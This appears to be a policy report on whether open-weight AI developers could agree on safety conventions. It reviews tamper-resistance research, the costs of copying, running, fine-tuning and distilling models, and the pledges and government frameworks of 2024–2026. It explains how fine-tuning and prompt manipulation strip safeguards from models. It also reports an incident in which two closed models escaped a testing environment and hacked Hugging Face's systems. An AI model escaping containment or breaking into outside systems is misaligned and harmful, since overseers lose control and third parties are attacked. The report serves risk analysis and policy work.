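The most damaging test used harmless data. Qi and colleagues reason that training on unrelated material cannot restore knowledge that a model no longer has. With both TAR and RepNoise, such training largely restored the knowledge, so these defences had apparently made it hard to reach but left it in the weights. O'Brien's filtered models passed the same kind of test. This result is stronger evidence for filtering than the step count, because it concerns what the model contains and depends less on the attackers' skill.

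Qi and colleagues quote a claim that TAR resists up to 5,000 fine-tuning steps. A revised version of the TAR paper, which cites their re-test, claims that it resists hundreds of steps.

*TamperTest* (Dahlgren and Muhamed, 2026) compared eleven models by multiplying safety by general ability throughout a 500-step attack. The TAR model came last, with a very high safety score of 0.917 but a general ability score that collapsed to 0.144. That safety score means the model answered only about 8 per cent of the hazardous questions correctly. Guessing would have got 25 per cent, so the model had probably stopped giving usable answers at all. Together with the re-test, this suggests that some kinds of fine-tuning break a TAR model and others recover its hazardous knowledge.

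Two other defences in the comparison scored 0.321 and 0.297, against 0.316 for a similar Llama model with no special defence. With only 100 questions per benchmark, differences this small could easily be due to chance.

All these attacks involve fine-tuning, but attackers have other options. In *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks*, Kuo, Smith and Yadav (2026) tested recent defences with well-known methods that require no fine-tuning. Attack success rates rose from below 10 per cent to between 16 and 96 per cent, depending on the defence and the test. *Beyond Harmful Fine-Tuning*, a 2026 conference paper, argues that these other options make resistance to fine-tuning an incomplete measure. Someone running a model at home can manipulate its prompts or its internal activity with much less effort than retraining it would take.

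Casper and colleagues conclude that the best tamper-resistant training withstands only several hundred fine-tuning steps in tests by outsiders, although papers proposing new defences often report resistance to thousands of examples or more. Methods that last longer tend to damage the model's knowledge and fluency. The several-hundred-step estimate does not cover filtering, and the 10,000-step result for filtering still comes from the filter's developers.

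### Larger models lose more when safeguards fail

Dombrowski and colleagues measured how the effect of safeguards varies with model size. They tested Llama-3 models from 1 to 405 billion parameters and Qwen-2.5 models from 0.5 to 72 billion, before and after removing the safeguards. For each model, they multiplied its accuracy on WMDP by the share of openly dangerous requests it answered. They call the product the model's effective dangerous capability. The safety gap is how much this capability rises when the safeguards are removed.

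The gap widened as models grew, partly because larger models have more knowledge for refusal training to hide. Suppose that a small and a large model each answer 10 per cent of dangerous requests with their safeguards intact and 90 per cent with them stripped. If the small model gets 40 per cent of the knowledge questions right, its score rises from 0.04 to 0.36. If the large model gets 80 per cent right, its score rises from 0.08 to 0.72. The large model's gap is twice as wide, although stripping weakened both models' safeguards by the same amount.

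Dahlgren and Muhamed found no sign that larger models resist tampering better, though they tested only models with up to 8 billion parameters. If the same is true of the largest models, removing safeguards becomes more rewarding as models grow, but no harder.

The scores are rough because Dombrowski and colleagues used an AI model to write the dangerous requests, and because correct answers to a quiz don't show that a model could guide someone through laboratory work. The gap between the scores before and after safeguards are removed is also a poor target for a safety rule, since it is zero both for a model with no safeguards and for a model that knows nothing dangerous. It would be better to base a rule on the score after removal, which is low only for the model that knows nothing dangerous.

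### What a convention could reasonably require

A rule that every open-weight model must have durable safeguards would require something no training method has achieved under outside testing. Developers could more realistically agree to make release decisions as if the model had no refusal training. They would run a tampering evaluation, as OpenAI did for gpt-oss, and judge the model by the result. *Beyond the Binary* proposes tiers of openness in which developers can release a model more widely if they demonstrate its safety. On present evidence, refusals should count for very little in the most open tier. They are still worth including, since many users will never try to remove them.

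For biological and perhaps chemical weapons, a convention could ask developers to filter the pretraining data of new models. Filtering takes little computing power, and O'Brien and colleagues have published their code, so developers needn't each write their own. The main drawbacks are that a crude filter also removes harmless documents and that legitimate researchers lose a model with knowledge of the field. Developers have to filter before pretraining starts, so the rule couldn't sensibly apply to finished models unless methods such as REX are shown to work. Like other rules of restraint, it would fail if one holdout released an equally capable unfiltered model.

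Developers who claim that a safeguard is durable should say what it is durable against. Qi and colleagues compare this to the ratings for household safes, one of which certifies that a safe will resist an expert with common burglary tools for 15 minutes. A developer making a comparable claim about a model would state the kinds of tampering tested, the amount of effort, and the attacker's best result from repeated runs. An average is misleading here because 20 of the 28 attacks that Qi and colleagues counted in the TAR evaluation were variations on one method using one dataset.

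The number of training steps alone is too imprecise for such a rating. The 500-step attacks in TamperTest used at most about 8 million tokens, while the longest attacks on the filtered models used 305 million. O'Brien and colleagues also note that anyone able to run 100 steps can almost certainly run thousands, and they expect good training data to be harder to get. A rating should therefore include the amount and quality of the hazardous text the testers had.

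At a minimum, a safeguard against hazardous knowledge should survive fine-tuning on harmless data. Businesses routinely fine-tune open models this way, the test requires no dangerous material, and filtering pretraining data has already passed it in small models.

None of this helps much with cyberattacks until someone shows that a model can be good at defending software and bad at attacking it. Until then, developers would have to control that risk by withholding the weights or giving defenders access before releasing them.

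## What it costs to copy, run, alter and reproduce a model

How well a safety convention works depends partly on how much it costs to get around. Copying a model's files, running the model, altering it, and reproducing it each weaken a different kind of agreement, and their costs range from almost nothing to many millions of dollars. People can reproduce a model from scratch or by distillation (training a new model on another model's outputs).

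### Copying

Z.ai published the weights of GLM-5.3, one of the strongest open-weight models, in August 2026. The files take up about 756 GB, according to Z.ai's Hugging Face page for the model, *GLM-5.3* (2026). Downloading them takes about an hour and 40 minutes at one gigabit per second. Users need no approval from Z.ai, and the page shows 442,064 downloads.

Each additional copy takes up only disk space. Thinking Machines Lab released its open model, Inkling, under a licence that lets anyone redistribute it, and someone unconnected to the company has put a copy on Hugging Face under the same name.

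Developers can't effectively withdraw a dangerous model, even if they agree to, because copying is cheap and anyone with a saved copy can put the model back into circulation. Staged release avoids this problem only until the last stage, and only if no early tester leaks the files.

### Running

The main barrier to running a model is memory, because a computer has to hold the model's weights there to run it at a useful speed. GLM-5.3 has about 744 billion weights, or parameters. Z.ai gave that number in the model card for *GLM-5*, an earlier model in the same family. Some reports give a figure about 1 per cent higher, 753 billion, which SemiAnalysis, a research firm, traces to a count of everything in the published files.

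Stored at 16 bits per weight, the model fills 1,508 GB. People shrink it by rounding each weight so that it takes fewer bits. The smallest version in Unsloth's *GLM-5.3* (2026), a guide from a company that makes compressed models, is 217 GB, and

217 billion bytes × 8 bits ÷ 744 billion weights ≈ 2.3 bits per weight.

Rounding this severe degrades the model. The smallest version's most likely next token matches the original's about 73 per cent of the time, compared with 94 per cent for a 467 GB version.

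Cornelißen (2026), in *GLM-5.3*, calculates that a desktop computer costing about 10,000 euros could barely load the 467 GB version of the model. He calls the hardware requirement brutal and thinks the model is practical mainly for hosting companies and firms with their own clusters. Thinking Machines Lab's *Inkling Model Card* (2026) specifies 2 TB of graphics-chip memory for Inkling, which means eight Nvidia B300 chips, or 600 GB for a compressed version.

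How much this barrier protects people depends on the kind of misuse. In Unsloth's *1-bit GLM-5.2 GGUF vs. Claude 4.8 Opus vs. GPT-5.5*, a model of the same size as GLM-5.3 ran on a desktop Mac at about 21.6 tokens per second, which is faster than most people read. That is enough for asking questions. An automated cyberattack can use 100 million tokens, and generating that many at the same speed would take almost eight weeks. (A real attack would take less, because much of the total is text that the model reads, and reading is faster.)

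Attackers in a hurry can rent computers instead. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests models for dangerous abilities. Its *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* puts the cost of a simulated attack of 100 million tokens at about $85 with Anthropic's closed model Claude Opus 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro.

Running a capable model is also getting easier. Z.ai released GLM-5.2 in June 2026 and a smaller model, GLM-5.3-Flash, in August. The smaller model performs better, according to Unsloth's *GLM-5.3-Flash*, and its most compressed version needs 102 GB of memory, less than half what GLM-5.2 needs.

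Cornelißen argues that GLM-5.3 helps attackers less than the headlines suggest, since anyone who can afford the hardware could have paid $20 for access to a closed model. But he points out that nobody can lock a user out of a model running on their own machine. Low running costs therefore weaken agreements about services, such as hosting companies' promises to check accounts and watch for misuse. Those measures still catch people who won't buy or rent hardware, but someone planning a serious crime has good reason to spend 10,000 euros to avoid them.

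### Altering

A standard rule of thumb gives the computing work needed for training:

operations ≈ 6 × active parameters × tokens.

During training, the computer does one multiplication and one addition with each active parameter to get the model's prediction for a token. Working out how to correct the parameters takes about four more operations each, for a total of about six. Only active parameters count because a mixture-of-experts model such as Inkling uses a small share of its parameters for each token. Thinking Machines Lab reports that Inkling has 975 billion parameters, of which 41 billion are active, and that it was pretrained on 45 trillion tokens.

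| Training applied to Inkling | Tokens | Operations |
|---|---|---|
| Original pretraining | 45 trillion | 1.1 × 10²⁵ |
| A run as long as the longest attack on O'Brien's filtered models | 305 million | 7.5 × 10¹⁹ |
| Modest fine-tuning | 10 million | 2.5 × 10¹⁸ |

The modest run takes 4.5 million times less computation than pretraining. If a rented chip does 400 trillion useful operations per second and costs $3 an hour, pretraining costs about $23 million and the modest run about $5. Both real bills would be higher. Thinking Machines also paid for failed experiments, staff and a long phase of reinforcement learning, in which the model made more than 30 million attempts at tasks. A fine-tuner has to rent enough chips to hold the whole model and will use them inefficiently. But even at a hundred times the estimate, the fine-tuning would cost about $500.

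Running a model takes about two operations per active parameter per token, so running Inkling through a simulated attack of 100 million tokens could take more compute than the modest fine-tuning run. Anyone with enough compute to use the model for a long attack probably has enough to alter it first.

Memory is a bigger obstacle to fine-tuning than arithmetic. Adjusting every weight takes several times as much memory as running the model, because the computer must also store information about how each weight is changing. A common shortcut, LoRA, leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small set of added ones. Users can also hire a fine-tuning service, such as Thinking Machines' Tinker. In a demonstration on Tinker, Inkling took about 27 minutes to write and run a job to fine-tune itself not to use the letter "e". A service like this can refuse customers, but someone who rents chips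 can fine-tune a model without it.

The right training data can also be easy to get. An attacker needs only a small number of harmful examples to remove a model's refusals, and Tse and colleagues cite research in which the safety-trained model itself could be prompted to write them. Good text for restoring knowledge that was filtered out is harder to find.

Further training can also add abilities. GLM-5.3 has the same pretrained base as GLM-5.2, and all the improvement came from later training. GLM-5.3 scored 54.4 on ExploitBench, a test of turning software flaws into working attacks, up from 24.4 for GLM-5.2. Few outsiders have Z.ai's skill or computers, but any that did could have tried the same thing, because the weights of GLM-5.2 were public.

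Because models are cheap to alter, agreements about safeguards trained into the weights are weaker, as the tampering experiments suggest. Agreements about testing are weaker too, because a test result describes the model on the day of release, and a derivative may be considerably more dangerous a few months later. Tse and colleagues respond that developers should judge an open-weight model by the most a well-resourced group could get out of it.

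### One capable team can serve everyone else

Tse and colleagues sort the people who might misuse a model into four tiers. Z.ai and the Beijing-based organisation Concordia AI developed the framework together.

| Tier | What its members can do |
|---|---|
| Ordinary users | Run a model as it comes, with published tricks for getting past refusals |
| Skilled developers | Fine-tune or edit a model on a single machine with public tools |
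| Professional teams | Retrain all of a model's weights and build automated systems around it |
| Well-resourced actors | Match a developer's own staff, private data and computers |

Looking at each tier separately understates the risk from the largest models, even though most people can't alter them. According to the framework, misuse of these models is concentrated among well-resourced actors, but the lower tiers don't have to do the difficult work themselves. A professional team can remove the safeguards once and upload the result, and an ordinary user can then download it like any other model.

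Removing a model's safeguards is a one-time expense, and copying the altered model costs almost nothing. Suppose a team spends $20,000 on removing the safeguards and 10,000 people download the altered version. The work has cost $2 per user. A safeguard that makes tampering ten times as expensive raises this to $20. It would do much more against a lone attacker, who has to pay the full $200,000.

Tamper resistance is therefore most useful if the people able to defeat it keep the result to themselves. Some probably would, since a government or criminal group that has built a better hacking tool gains nothing by giving it to rivals. Hobbyists and researchers who object to refusals on principle want to share their altered models, and only one of them has to release a model for others to get it. Ordinary users would then avoid the cost of altering the model, but they would still have to pay for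 hardware that can run it.

### Where European law draws the line

The European Union's AI Act requires the "provider" of a general-purpose model to document it, among other duties. Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025), anyone who significantly changes a model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk may become the provider of a new model. Technology's Legal Edge explains in *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025) that regulators decide case by case, but will generally presume a significant change if the modification took more than a third of the computing used to train the original.

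A third of Inkling's training compute is about 3.7 × 10²⁴ operations, equivalent to training it on 15 trillion tokens. Fine-tuning it on ten million tokens takes 1.5 million times less. Even O'Brien's longest attack, on a much smaller model trained on only 550 billion tokens, used about 600 times less compute than a third of that model's training.

A modifier who can't find out or estimate the original figure uses a fixed value instead. According to the law firm Freshfields, this is a third of 10²⁵ operations for models with systemic risk and a third of 10²³ for others. Someone fine-tuning Inkling would have to train on more than 130 billion tokens to reach the lower value.

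The European Commission (2025) included a section on reviewing and updating the guidelines, so the one-third fraction could change. Tse and colleagues' 2026 framework still presents the underlying rule about significant changes as current but does not repeat that figure.

The high threshold spares small businesses from paperwork each time they adapt a model, and Technology's Legal Edge reports that, according to the guidelines, few current modifications are expected to reach it. But it leaves a gap, because fine-tuning can give a model new biases and risks without obliging anyone to update its documentation (Orrick, *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs*, 2025). Responsibility seems to stay with the original developer, which did not make the change and may not know about it. One exception is a company that sells the altered model under its own name or trademark.

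A convention that used this threshold would exempt almost every derivative from new tests, including versions with no safeguards left. It would be better to base the need for new tests on what changed than on how much computing the change took. Tse and colleagues recommend that developers repeat the relevant tests after any material change to the training data, the later training, the architecture, the model's tools or the way it is released. A convention could extend this recommendation to companies that publish derivatives, and limit the tests to what the change might have affected to keep the burden small.

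Rules that set thresholds by training compute also depend on disclosure. Anyone can calculate the figure for Inkling because Thinking Machines published both its active parameter count and its number of training tokens. For GLM-5.3, the nearest equivalent is the model card for GLM-5, which lists 40 billion active parameters and 28.5 trillion tokens. That works out to about 6.8 × 10²⁴ operations, not counting any training Z.ai has done since.

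### How soon someone else catches up

Reproducing a leading model from scratch is the only one of these that remains expensive. Thinking Machines had raised $2 billion before it released any product, according to Axios' *Mira Murati's Thinking Machines debuts first AI model*, and the company acknowledges that its model, Inkling, is not the strongest available. Few developers can spend this much, so an agreement among them to withhold a dangerous ability could delay its spread until an outsider caught up.

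In July 2026, AISI estimated how long open models take to match closed ones at hacking. It gives both the same tasks, finds a closed model that did about as well as the new open one, and counts the months between their releases. One set of 70 tasks ranges from problems for people with little knowledge of security to ones for experts with ten years' experience. Each model gets five attempts per task. GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, released that February. DeepSeek V4-Pro matched Claude Opus 4.5, released five months earlier.

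AISI also has models attack simulated computer networks without human help. One attack has 32 steps across about 20 machines and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. Over ten runs, GLM-5.2 got about as far as Opus 4.5, which was nearly seven months older. AISI gives this result less weight because it has fewer networks than tasks, and because a model may get stuck because it plans poorly rather than because it lacks hacking skill.

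Together these results put the lag at four to seven months, down from a range of six to ten months for open models released between January and September 2025. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* earlier estimated a lag of four to eight months for AI abilities in general, based on other organisations' data.

The hacking estimate may be slightly too long, since AISI did not tune the open models for best performance, but it may be too short for the most advanced abilities. Two closed models released in April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, made some of the largest jumps AISI had seen, and AISI did not predict when open models would match them. AISI and its American counterpart later tested Moonshot's Kimi K3. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that Kimi K3 beat GLM-5.2 at exploiting flaws in the Chrome browser but was far behind the leading American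 models.

The lag also varies with the task. In the scores that Unsloth lists, GLM-5.3 is slightly ahead of Anthropic's closed model Claude Fable 5 on CyberGym, a test of finding software flaws (84.5 against 83.8), but well behind on ExploitBench, which tests for working attacks (54.4 against 78.0). In August 2026, developers who agreed to hold back a model because it finds flaws too well would have gained almost no time, though they would have gained more if their concern was working attacks.

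An agreement that leaves out even one leading open-weight developer should therefore delay open access to a new hacking ability until about four to seven months after the first closed release. If all the leaders joined, the delay would last until the next developer caught up, and nobody has measured how long that would take. Once the ability is openly available, it is likely to be cheaper to use. On tasks that both models solved every time, AISI paid $12.50 per task for Opus 4.5 and $0.28 for DeepSeek V4-Pro.

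### The dispute over distillation

Distillation may be one reason the lag is so short. A stronger model's answers serve as worked examples, so the weaker model's developer has less to discover by trial and error. Training a model of Inkling's size on ten billion tokens of such answers would take about 2.5 × 10²¹ operations, or 1/4,500 of the operations used to pretrain it. The developer still needs a pretrained model to start from but can download one.

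Some distillation is open and uncontroversial. Thinking Machines says it began Inkling's later training with text generated by other open-weight models, including Moonshot's Kimi K2.5. This step took a small fraction of the computing in that phase, and most of the computing went to reinforcement learning.

American companies, including OpenAI, have accused Chinese developers of distillation, or training on the outputs of their closed models, without permission. People disagree about how much of the Chinese models' progress this would explain. The Decoder suggests that distillation may account for Kimi K3's weakness at the hardest attacks. That is plausible, because closed models often refuse to write working attacks, which would leave few examples to copy. But a developer with fewer chips, or less interest in hacking, could produce a model with the same weakness. GLM-5.3's rapid improvement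 on ExploitBench doesn't show whether Z.ai used distillation, since it could have achieved that improvement with or without other models' answers.

Who needs to join a convention depends partly on how much open-weight developers rely on closed models. If that reliance is heavy, closed developers can lengthen the lag between closed and open-weight models by watching for customers who collect answers in bulk. Closed developers would have to act together, because a single company with lax checks could supply everyone. If open-weight developers could progress nearly as fast alone, such checks would achieve little. Either way, nobody can apply them to an open-weight model.

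Hedlin proposes a legal market instead, in which closed developers would sell American open-weight developers the right to distil their models. He wants the United States to lead in safer open models, and sellers could require tampering evaluations as a condition of sale. But the better this market worked, the sooner anyone could download weights with the abilities of closed models.

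## Pledges and risk frameworks that developers have signed or written

If the leading open-weight developers all withheld a dangerous capability, they could delay its spread, but if even one refused, the delay would shrink to a few months. Most of these developers have signed some pledge about dangerous models since 2024. Few of the pledges treat open weights separately, and almost all let each company judge its own compliance.

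### Seoul and the company frameworks

In May 2024, at an international summit in Seoul, sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, and four more joined later. Each company promised to publish a protocol for evaluating its models for severe risks and managing those risks. Each also promised to set thresholds for intolerable risk, and not to deploy a model if it could not keep the risks below them. The companies also agreed to secure their unreleased weights. The commitments have no separate rules for open releases, and nobody is appointed to check that companies comply.

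Six of the ten leading open-weight developers signed: Google, Meta, Mistral, Nvidia, OpenAI and Z.ai (then called Zhipu). *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), by METR, an American organisation that evaluates AI models, lists twelve companies that had published a protocol by December 2025. The list includes Google, Meta, Nvidia and OpenAI, but not Mistral or Z.ai. *Beyond the Binary* found in July 2025 that Mistral had published only a framework for moderating users' inputs, with no testing for dangerous capabilities. Mistral had also reportedly committed to the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, a voluntary guide to complying with the AI Act. Under the code, providers of the riskiest open models evaluate them, attack them in tests and report serious incidents, so Mistral may have promised more than its absence from METR's list suggests.

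METR checked the twelve protocols for nine elements. Those of Google, Meta and OpenAI have all nine. Nvidia's has five, and lacks thresholds for dangerous capabilities and conditions for halting a release, both of which matter more to an open-weight developer than to a closed one. Eleven of the twelve protocols include measures to prevent theft of the weights. These measures are central to a closed developer's safety plan but offer no protection once a developer has published the weights.

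The protocols also use different baselines. A model crosses OpenAI's threshold for biological weapons if it gives novices meaningful help compared with the tools available in 2021. Google DeepMind compares expected harm with the harm expected in a world without generative AI. Meta considers how far its model would "uniquely enable" someone to carry out a catastrophic plan. If a rival's open model could already help a novice make a known biological weapon, a new model with the same ability would still cross OpenAI's threshold, but Meta could argue that its model didn't uniquely enable anything. Developers who tried to merge their protocols into one convention would first have to settle the dispute over marginal risk.

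Outsiders have had trouble finding out whether companies follow their protocols. According to *Beyond the Binary*, Meta released its most advanced open-weight series in 2025 without a public assessment against its own framework. The framework did not promise to publish assessments, and Meta may have done the tests, but nobody outside the company could tell. California has since given part of the Seoul promise legal force. Senate Bill 53, which METR quotes, requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework and comply with it.

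### Chinese commitments and advice for the supply chain

In December 2024, seventeen Chinese companies, including Alibaba, DeepSeek and Zhipu, signed AI safety commitments organised by China's Artificial Intelligence Industry Alliance. The signatories promised measures much like those in Western pledges, including dedicated safety teams, tests in which staff try to make a model misbehave, and more openness about a model's limits. These commitments matter here mainly because Alibaba and DeepSeek signed them. Neither company was among the Seoul signatories, and an agreement on open weights would achieve little without them.

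Partnership on AI, a non-profit that brings together companies, researchers and civil society groups, published guidance on open models in July 2024. It is advice, so it has no signatories and nobody checks compliance. As Tse and colleagues describe it, the guidance divides responsibility among the developer, the people who adapt the model, the services that host it and the companies that build applications on it. Each can do something the others can't. For example, a developer can test a model before release, but only a host can take down an altered copy. Dividing responsibility this way suits open-weight models because one team can strip a model's safeguards for thousands of users. It also makes an agreement harder to reach, because there are ten leading developers but many people who publish derivatives.

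In July 2025 the Centre for Future Generations, a think tank in Brussels, published *Beyond the Binary* by Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel. The paper proposes that developers open a model only when credible evidence shows that they can mitigate its risks, and that the degree of openness rise with the strength of that evidence. Developers, funders and open-source communities would build the models and safeguards; AI safety institutes and other experts would set thresholds and assess the models; and governments would enforce the rules and prepare society for misuse. *Beyond the Binary* puts the burden of proof on developers and argues that waiting for clear evidence of harm could be a serious mistake when nobody can recall the weights.

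### The letters of July 2026

A year later, much of the American industry took nearly the opposite view. Moonshot's Kimi K3 had come close to matching the performance of the leading American models at a fraction of the cost. According to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026), the US government was weighing action against open models, including sanctions on Chinese developers accused of unauthorised distillation. Twenty-five companies and organisations responded on 24 July with an open letter, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026). Meta, Microsoft, Mistral, Nvidia and Hugging Face were among the first to sign. Google and OpenAI joined over the weekend, and an August copy of the letter lists about 270 names.

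The signatories ask policymakers to give start-ups and researchers access to computing power, to invest in shared datasets and evaluation tools, and to avoid premature restrictions on open models. They concede that open weights carry "real and distinct risks", because the developer loses control of them on release and modified versions are hard to trace or reverse. But they argue that defenders need models as capable as the ones attackers have, and that many outside researchers can find flaws that a closed developer would miss.

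An incident that month supports part of this argument. Two of OpenAI's most advanced models, both closed, escaped a testing environment and broke into Hugging Face's systems. Hugging Face counted 17,600 hacking actions in five days, according to Mitchell (2026) in *SCOOP*. Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* reports that when Hugging Face tried to study the attack logs, commercial closed models refused to help for security reasons, so it used open models on its own computers. The incident shows that a closed model's safeguards can hinder defenders, but one case can't show that open weights help defenders more than attackers overall.

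The letter commits its signatories to nothing. It does not mention testing before release, and it favours "protections tied to real and demonstrated harms". That principle is reasonable for most products, because a company can recall one that turns out to be harmful, but open weights cannot be withdrawn after the harm has been demonstrated. *Beyond the Binary* takes the opposite position and calls for proof of safety before release. A convention could avoid choosing between the two positions for most models by requiring proof of safety only above some level of capability.

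Anthropic, which sells closed models, did not sign. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, explained why on 27 July in *Our position on open-weights models*. He wrote that the company had never advocated a ban and that open models without dangerous capabilities are a public good. He argued that banning American businesses from using Chinese models would protect American AI companies from competition but would not stop criminals, who are unlikely to be operating as legitimate American businesses.

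Amodei also supports tighter controls on sales of advanced chips to China, action against large-scale distillation, and mandatory safety testing for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed. The tests would cover hacking, biology and alignment (whether a model pursues the goals its developers intended) and would exempt weaker models, such as those from start-ups and universities. He disputes the letter's claims that open weights necessarily make safeguards easier to develop and help defenders more than attackers. He fears that a capable model might quickly help someone weaponise a virus, while a defence would take years to develop and distribute.

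Axios observes that a company's source of income helps predict its position in the debate. Nvidia sells more chips when more companies run models, while OpenAI and Anthropic earn money by selling access to models that nobody else has. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, is among those who warn that scrutiny of open models could become regulatory capture, in which large companies use safety rules to keep out competitors. OpenAI is a less clear example of this link between income and position. Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) described the two companies as sharing a sceptical position two days before the letter appeared, and OpenAI signed it within days. A company can want more scrutiny of open models and still oppose a ban, so a signature on a broad letter is weak evidence of what a developer would accept.

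After the letter, Nvidia launched the Open Secure AI Alliance, which promotes open models for defence. On 28 July, employees of frontier AI companies published a letter of their own, *Pacing the Frontier*, which had 1,324 signatures according to Willison, a software developer who writes about AI. The signatures do not bind any company, though some signatories were senior enough to influence one.

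### A government review that leaves open models out

Amodei's proposal for mandatory testing went well beyond what the US government was preparing. In June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order calling for a voluntary review of advanced models before release. The government did not publish the resulting framework, but people briefed on it described it to reporters in August. According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), it covers closed models with "state-of-the-art capabilities" and "national security risks" but does not clearly define either phrase. Developers would give the government up to 30 days with a model before release, limit their own employees' access during that time, and log everyone who used it.

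The framework excludes open models. According to Axios, it also states that nothing in it should restrict open models after release. Mitchell reports that officials told companies they were considering adding open models later.

The Washington Examiner opinion article *Trump's AI exemption isn't an oversight gap. It's a national security masterstroke* defends the exemption on the grounds that people soon turn an open-weight model into thousands of variants, so a test of the original could become obsolete within days and still give users the impression that the government had approved it. It adds that compulsory tests would cost small developers proportionally more than large ones. The point about variants holds for a test of the model as released, but less so for a tampering evaluation. Such an evaluation can't anticipate every improvement, as GLM-5.3's progress on hacking tests showed, but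 it would identify models that are dangerous as soon as someone removes their refusals.

The exemption is easier to defend as a matter of priorities, since closed models reach most new abilities first and a government with few testers might sensibly start with them. But with an open model, a review before release is the government's only opportunity to act. The exemption also gives a developer a small extra reason to release its best model openly, because doing so would avoid even the voluntary 30-day period.

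Representative Don Beyer, quoted in JURIST's *Trump signs executive order calling for government access to frontier AI models*, criticised the order for letting companies release powerful models without meaningful evaluation. Under the framework, evaluation is voluntary for closed models and not requested for open ones.

### The September accord

In September 2026, after more incidents in which models broke into outside systems, the heads of several AI companies met President Trump at the White House. On 29 September, representatives of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, named after the term Trump prefers for AI. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes four layers of control for frontier models:

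- The company monitors a model's capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, including risks from hacking and from biological and chemical threats.
- An internal team checks that these controls work and that staff fix any problems.
- An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses the controls.
- An independent committee of the board receives reports from all of them and oversees the repairs.

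None of the four layers deals specifically with publishing weights, although four of the six signatories are leading open-weight developers. Developers cannot monitor deployment once people run a model on their own computers. The outside audit could help with an open-weight model only if it took place before the weights were published, and the accord as Mascellino describes it does not require that.

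The government announced no means of enforcement. Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that Trump called the accord "morally binding". The text leaves room for later laws, and Basu (2026) notes in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* that the participants already disagreed about how much more was necessary. Amodei called the accord only "a start", while Sacks presented it as proof that the companies were taking responsibility.

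For open-weight developers, the most useful part may be the companies' promise to meet regularly and agree on standards and best practices. Google, Meta, Nvidia and OpenAI could use those meetings to agree on a common tampering evaluation. However, the meetings would not include the Chinese developers, and few companies have joined both American and Chinese agreements.

| Developer | Signed the Seoul commitments | On METR's list of published protocols, December 2025 | Signed the July 2026 letter | Signed the September 2026 accord |
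|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Meta | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Nvidia | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| OpenAI | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Mistral | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Z.ai | Yes | No | No | No |
| Thinking Machines | No | No | No | No |
| Alibaba | No | No | No | No |
| DeepSeek | No | No | No | No |
| Moonshot AI | No | No | No | No |

Some signatures are missing for innocent reasons. Thinking Machines did not exist in May 2024, and nobody would expect Chinese companies to sign a letter about American leadership. But Z.ai is the only one of the four Chinese developers to have signed any of these documents. Moonshot, which makes the largest open-weight model, has signed none.

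Two closed developers, Anthropic and OpenAI, also made promises on their own. According to ABC News' *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (2026), Anthropic's Amodei announced a precautionary slowdown in September, and OpenAI's Sam Altman also scaled back his company's development. These slowdowns would also slow open-weight developers if they rely heavily on distilling closed models. Otherwise, open-weight developers would catch up sooner, and defenders would have less time between the first closed model with a dangerous ability and the first open one. Amodei warned that Chinese companies might eventually pull ahead.

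### Talks between the United States and China

Only the two governments could readily bring both groups of developers into one agreement. Amodei thinks that testing would have to be global to work, and that China might cooperate on preventing AI-assisted biological weapons because doing so is in its interest too.

Before Presidents Trump and Xi met in Beijing in May 2026, American media reported that misuse of open-source tools by non-state groups was one of three AI topics scheduled for discussion, along with unexpected behaviour by AI systems and autonomous weapons. The Wire China's *The AI Issue America and China Can Cooperate On Now* (2026) notes that neither government confirmed this. After the meeting, China announced a dialogue on AI but gave no date, and CSIS's *What the Trump-Xi Summit Revealed, and Left Unsaid, About U.S.-China Tech Competition* found no matching American statement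 at the time.

The two leaders met again in Washington in September and agreed to set up a channel for handling AI-related incidents. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* reports no major breakthroughs, and neither it nor ABC News mentions open weights among the results. The governments scheduled another exchange on AI for November. An incident channel could still help, for instance if a Chinese developer learned that someone had turned its model into a working cyberweapon. But it operates after something has gone wrong, and the decisions that matter for open weights come earlier. Sarah Kreps of Cornell University told ABC News that both countries want to avoid a catastrophe but also value AI as a way to compete, which makes aggressive joint action very difficult.

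### A framework written for open weights

The most detailed document on open releases came from China in 2026. In the *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, Tse and colleagues adapt a more general framework that Concordia AI had written with the Shanghai AI Lab. Much of the general framework works only if a developer can check who its users are, filter their requests and withdraw a model. The new framework follows the same six stages but replaces the parts that require this control.

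| Stage | What it asks of an open-weight developer |
|---|---|
| Risk identification | Work out how open release makes misuse and accidents likelier or harder to correct |
| Risk thresholds | Set warning levels lower than for a closed model |
| Risk analysis | Test the model after tampering and compare it with what is already available |
| Risk evaluation | Place the model in a green, yellow or red zone |
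| Risk mitigation | Rely mainly on measures that work before release, such as data filtering |
| Risk governance | Involve those who adapt, host and deploy the model |

The framework takes two kinds of threshold from its predecessor. Red lines are unacceptable outcomes, and yellow lines are early warnings. To decide how much lower these thresholds should be for an open model, a developer considers where people will use the model, who might misuse it, what those people could make it do with fine-tuning, and how well society could withstand the harm. A model crosses the threshold when the danger from the first three factors exceeds what society can withstand. An ability that is acceptable in a closed model can therefore be unacceptable in an open one.

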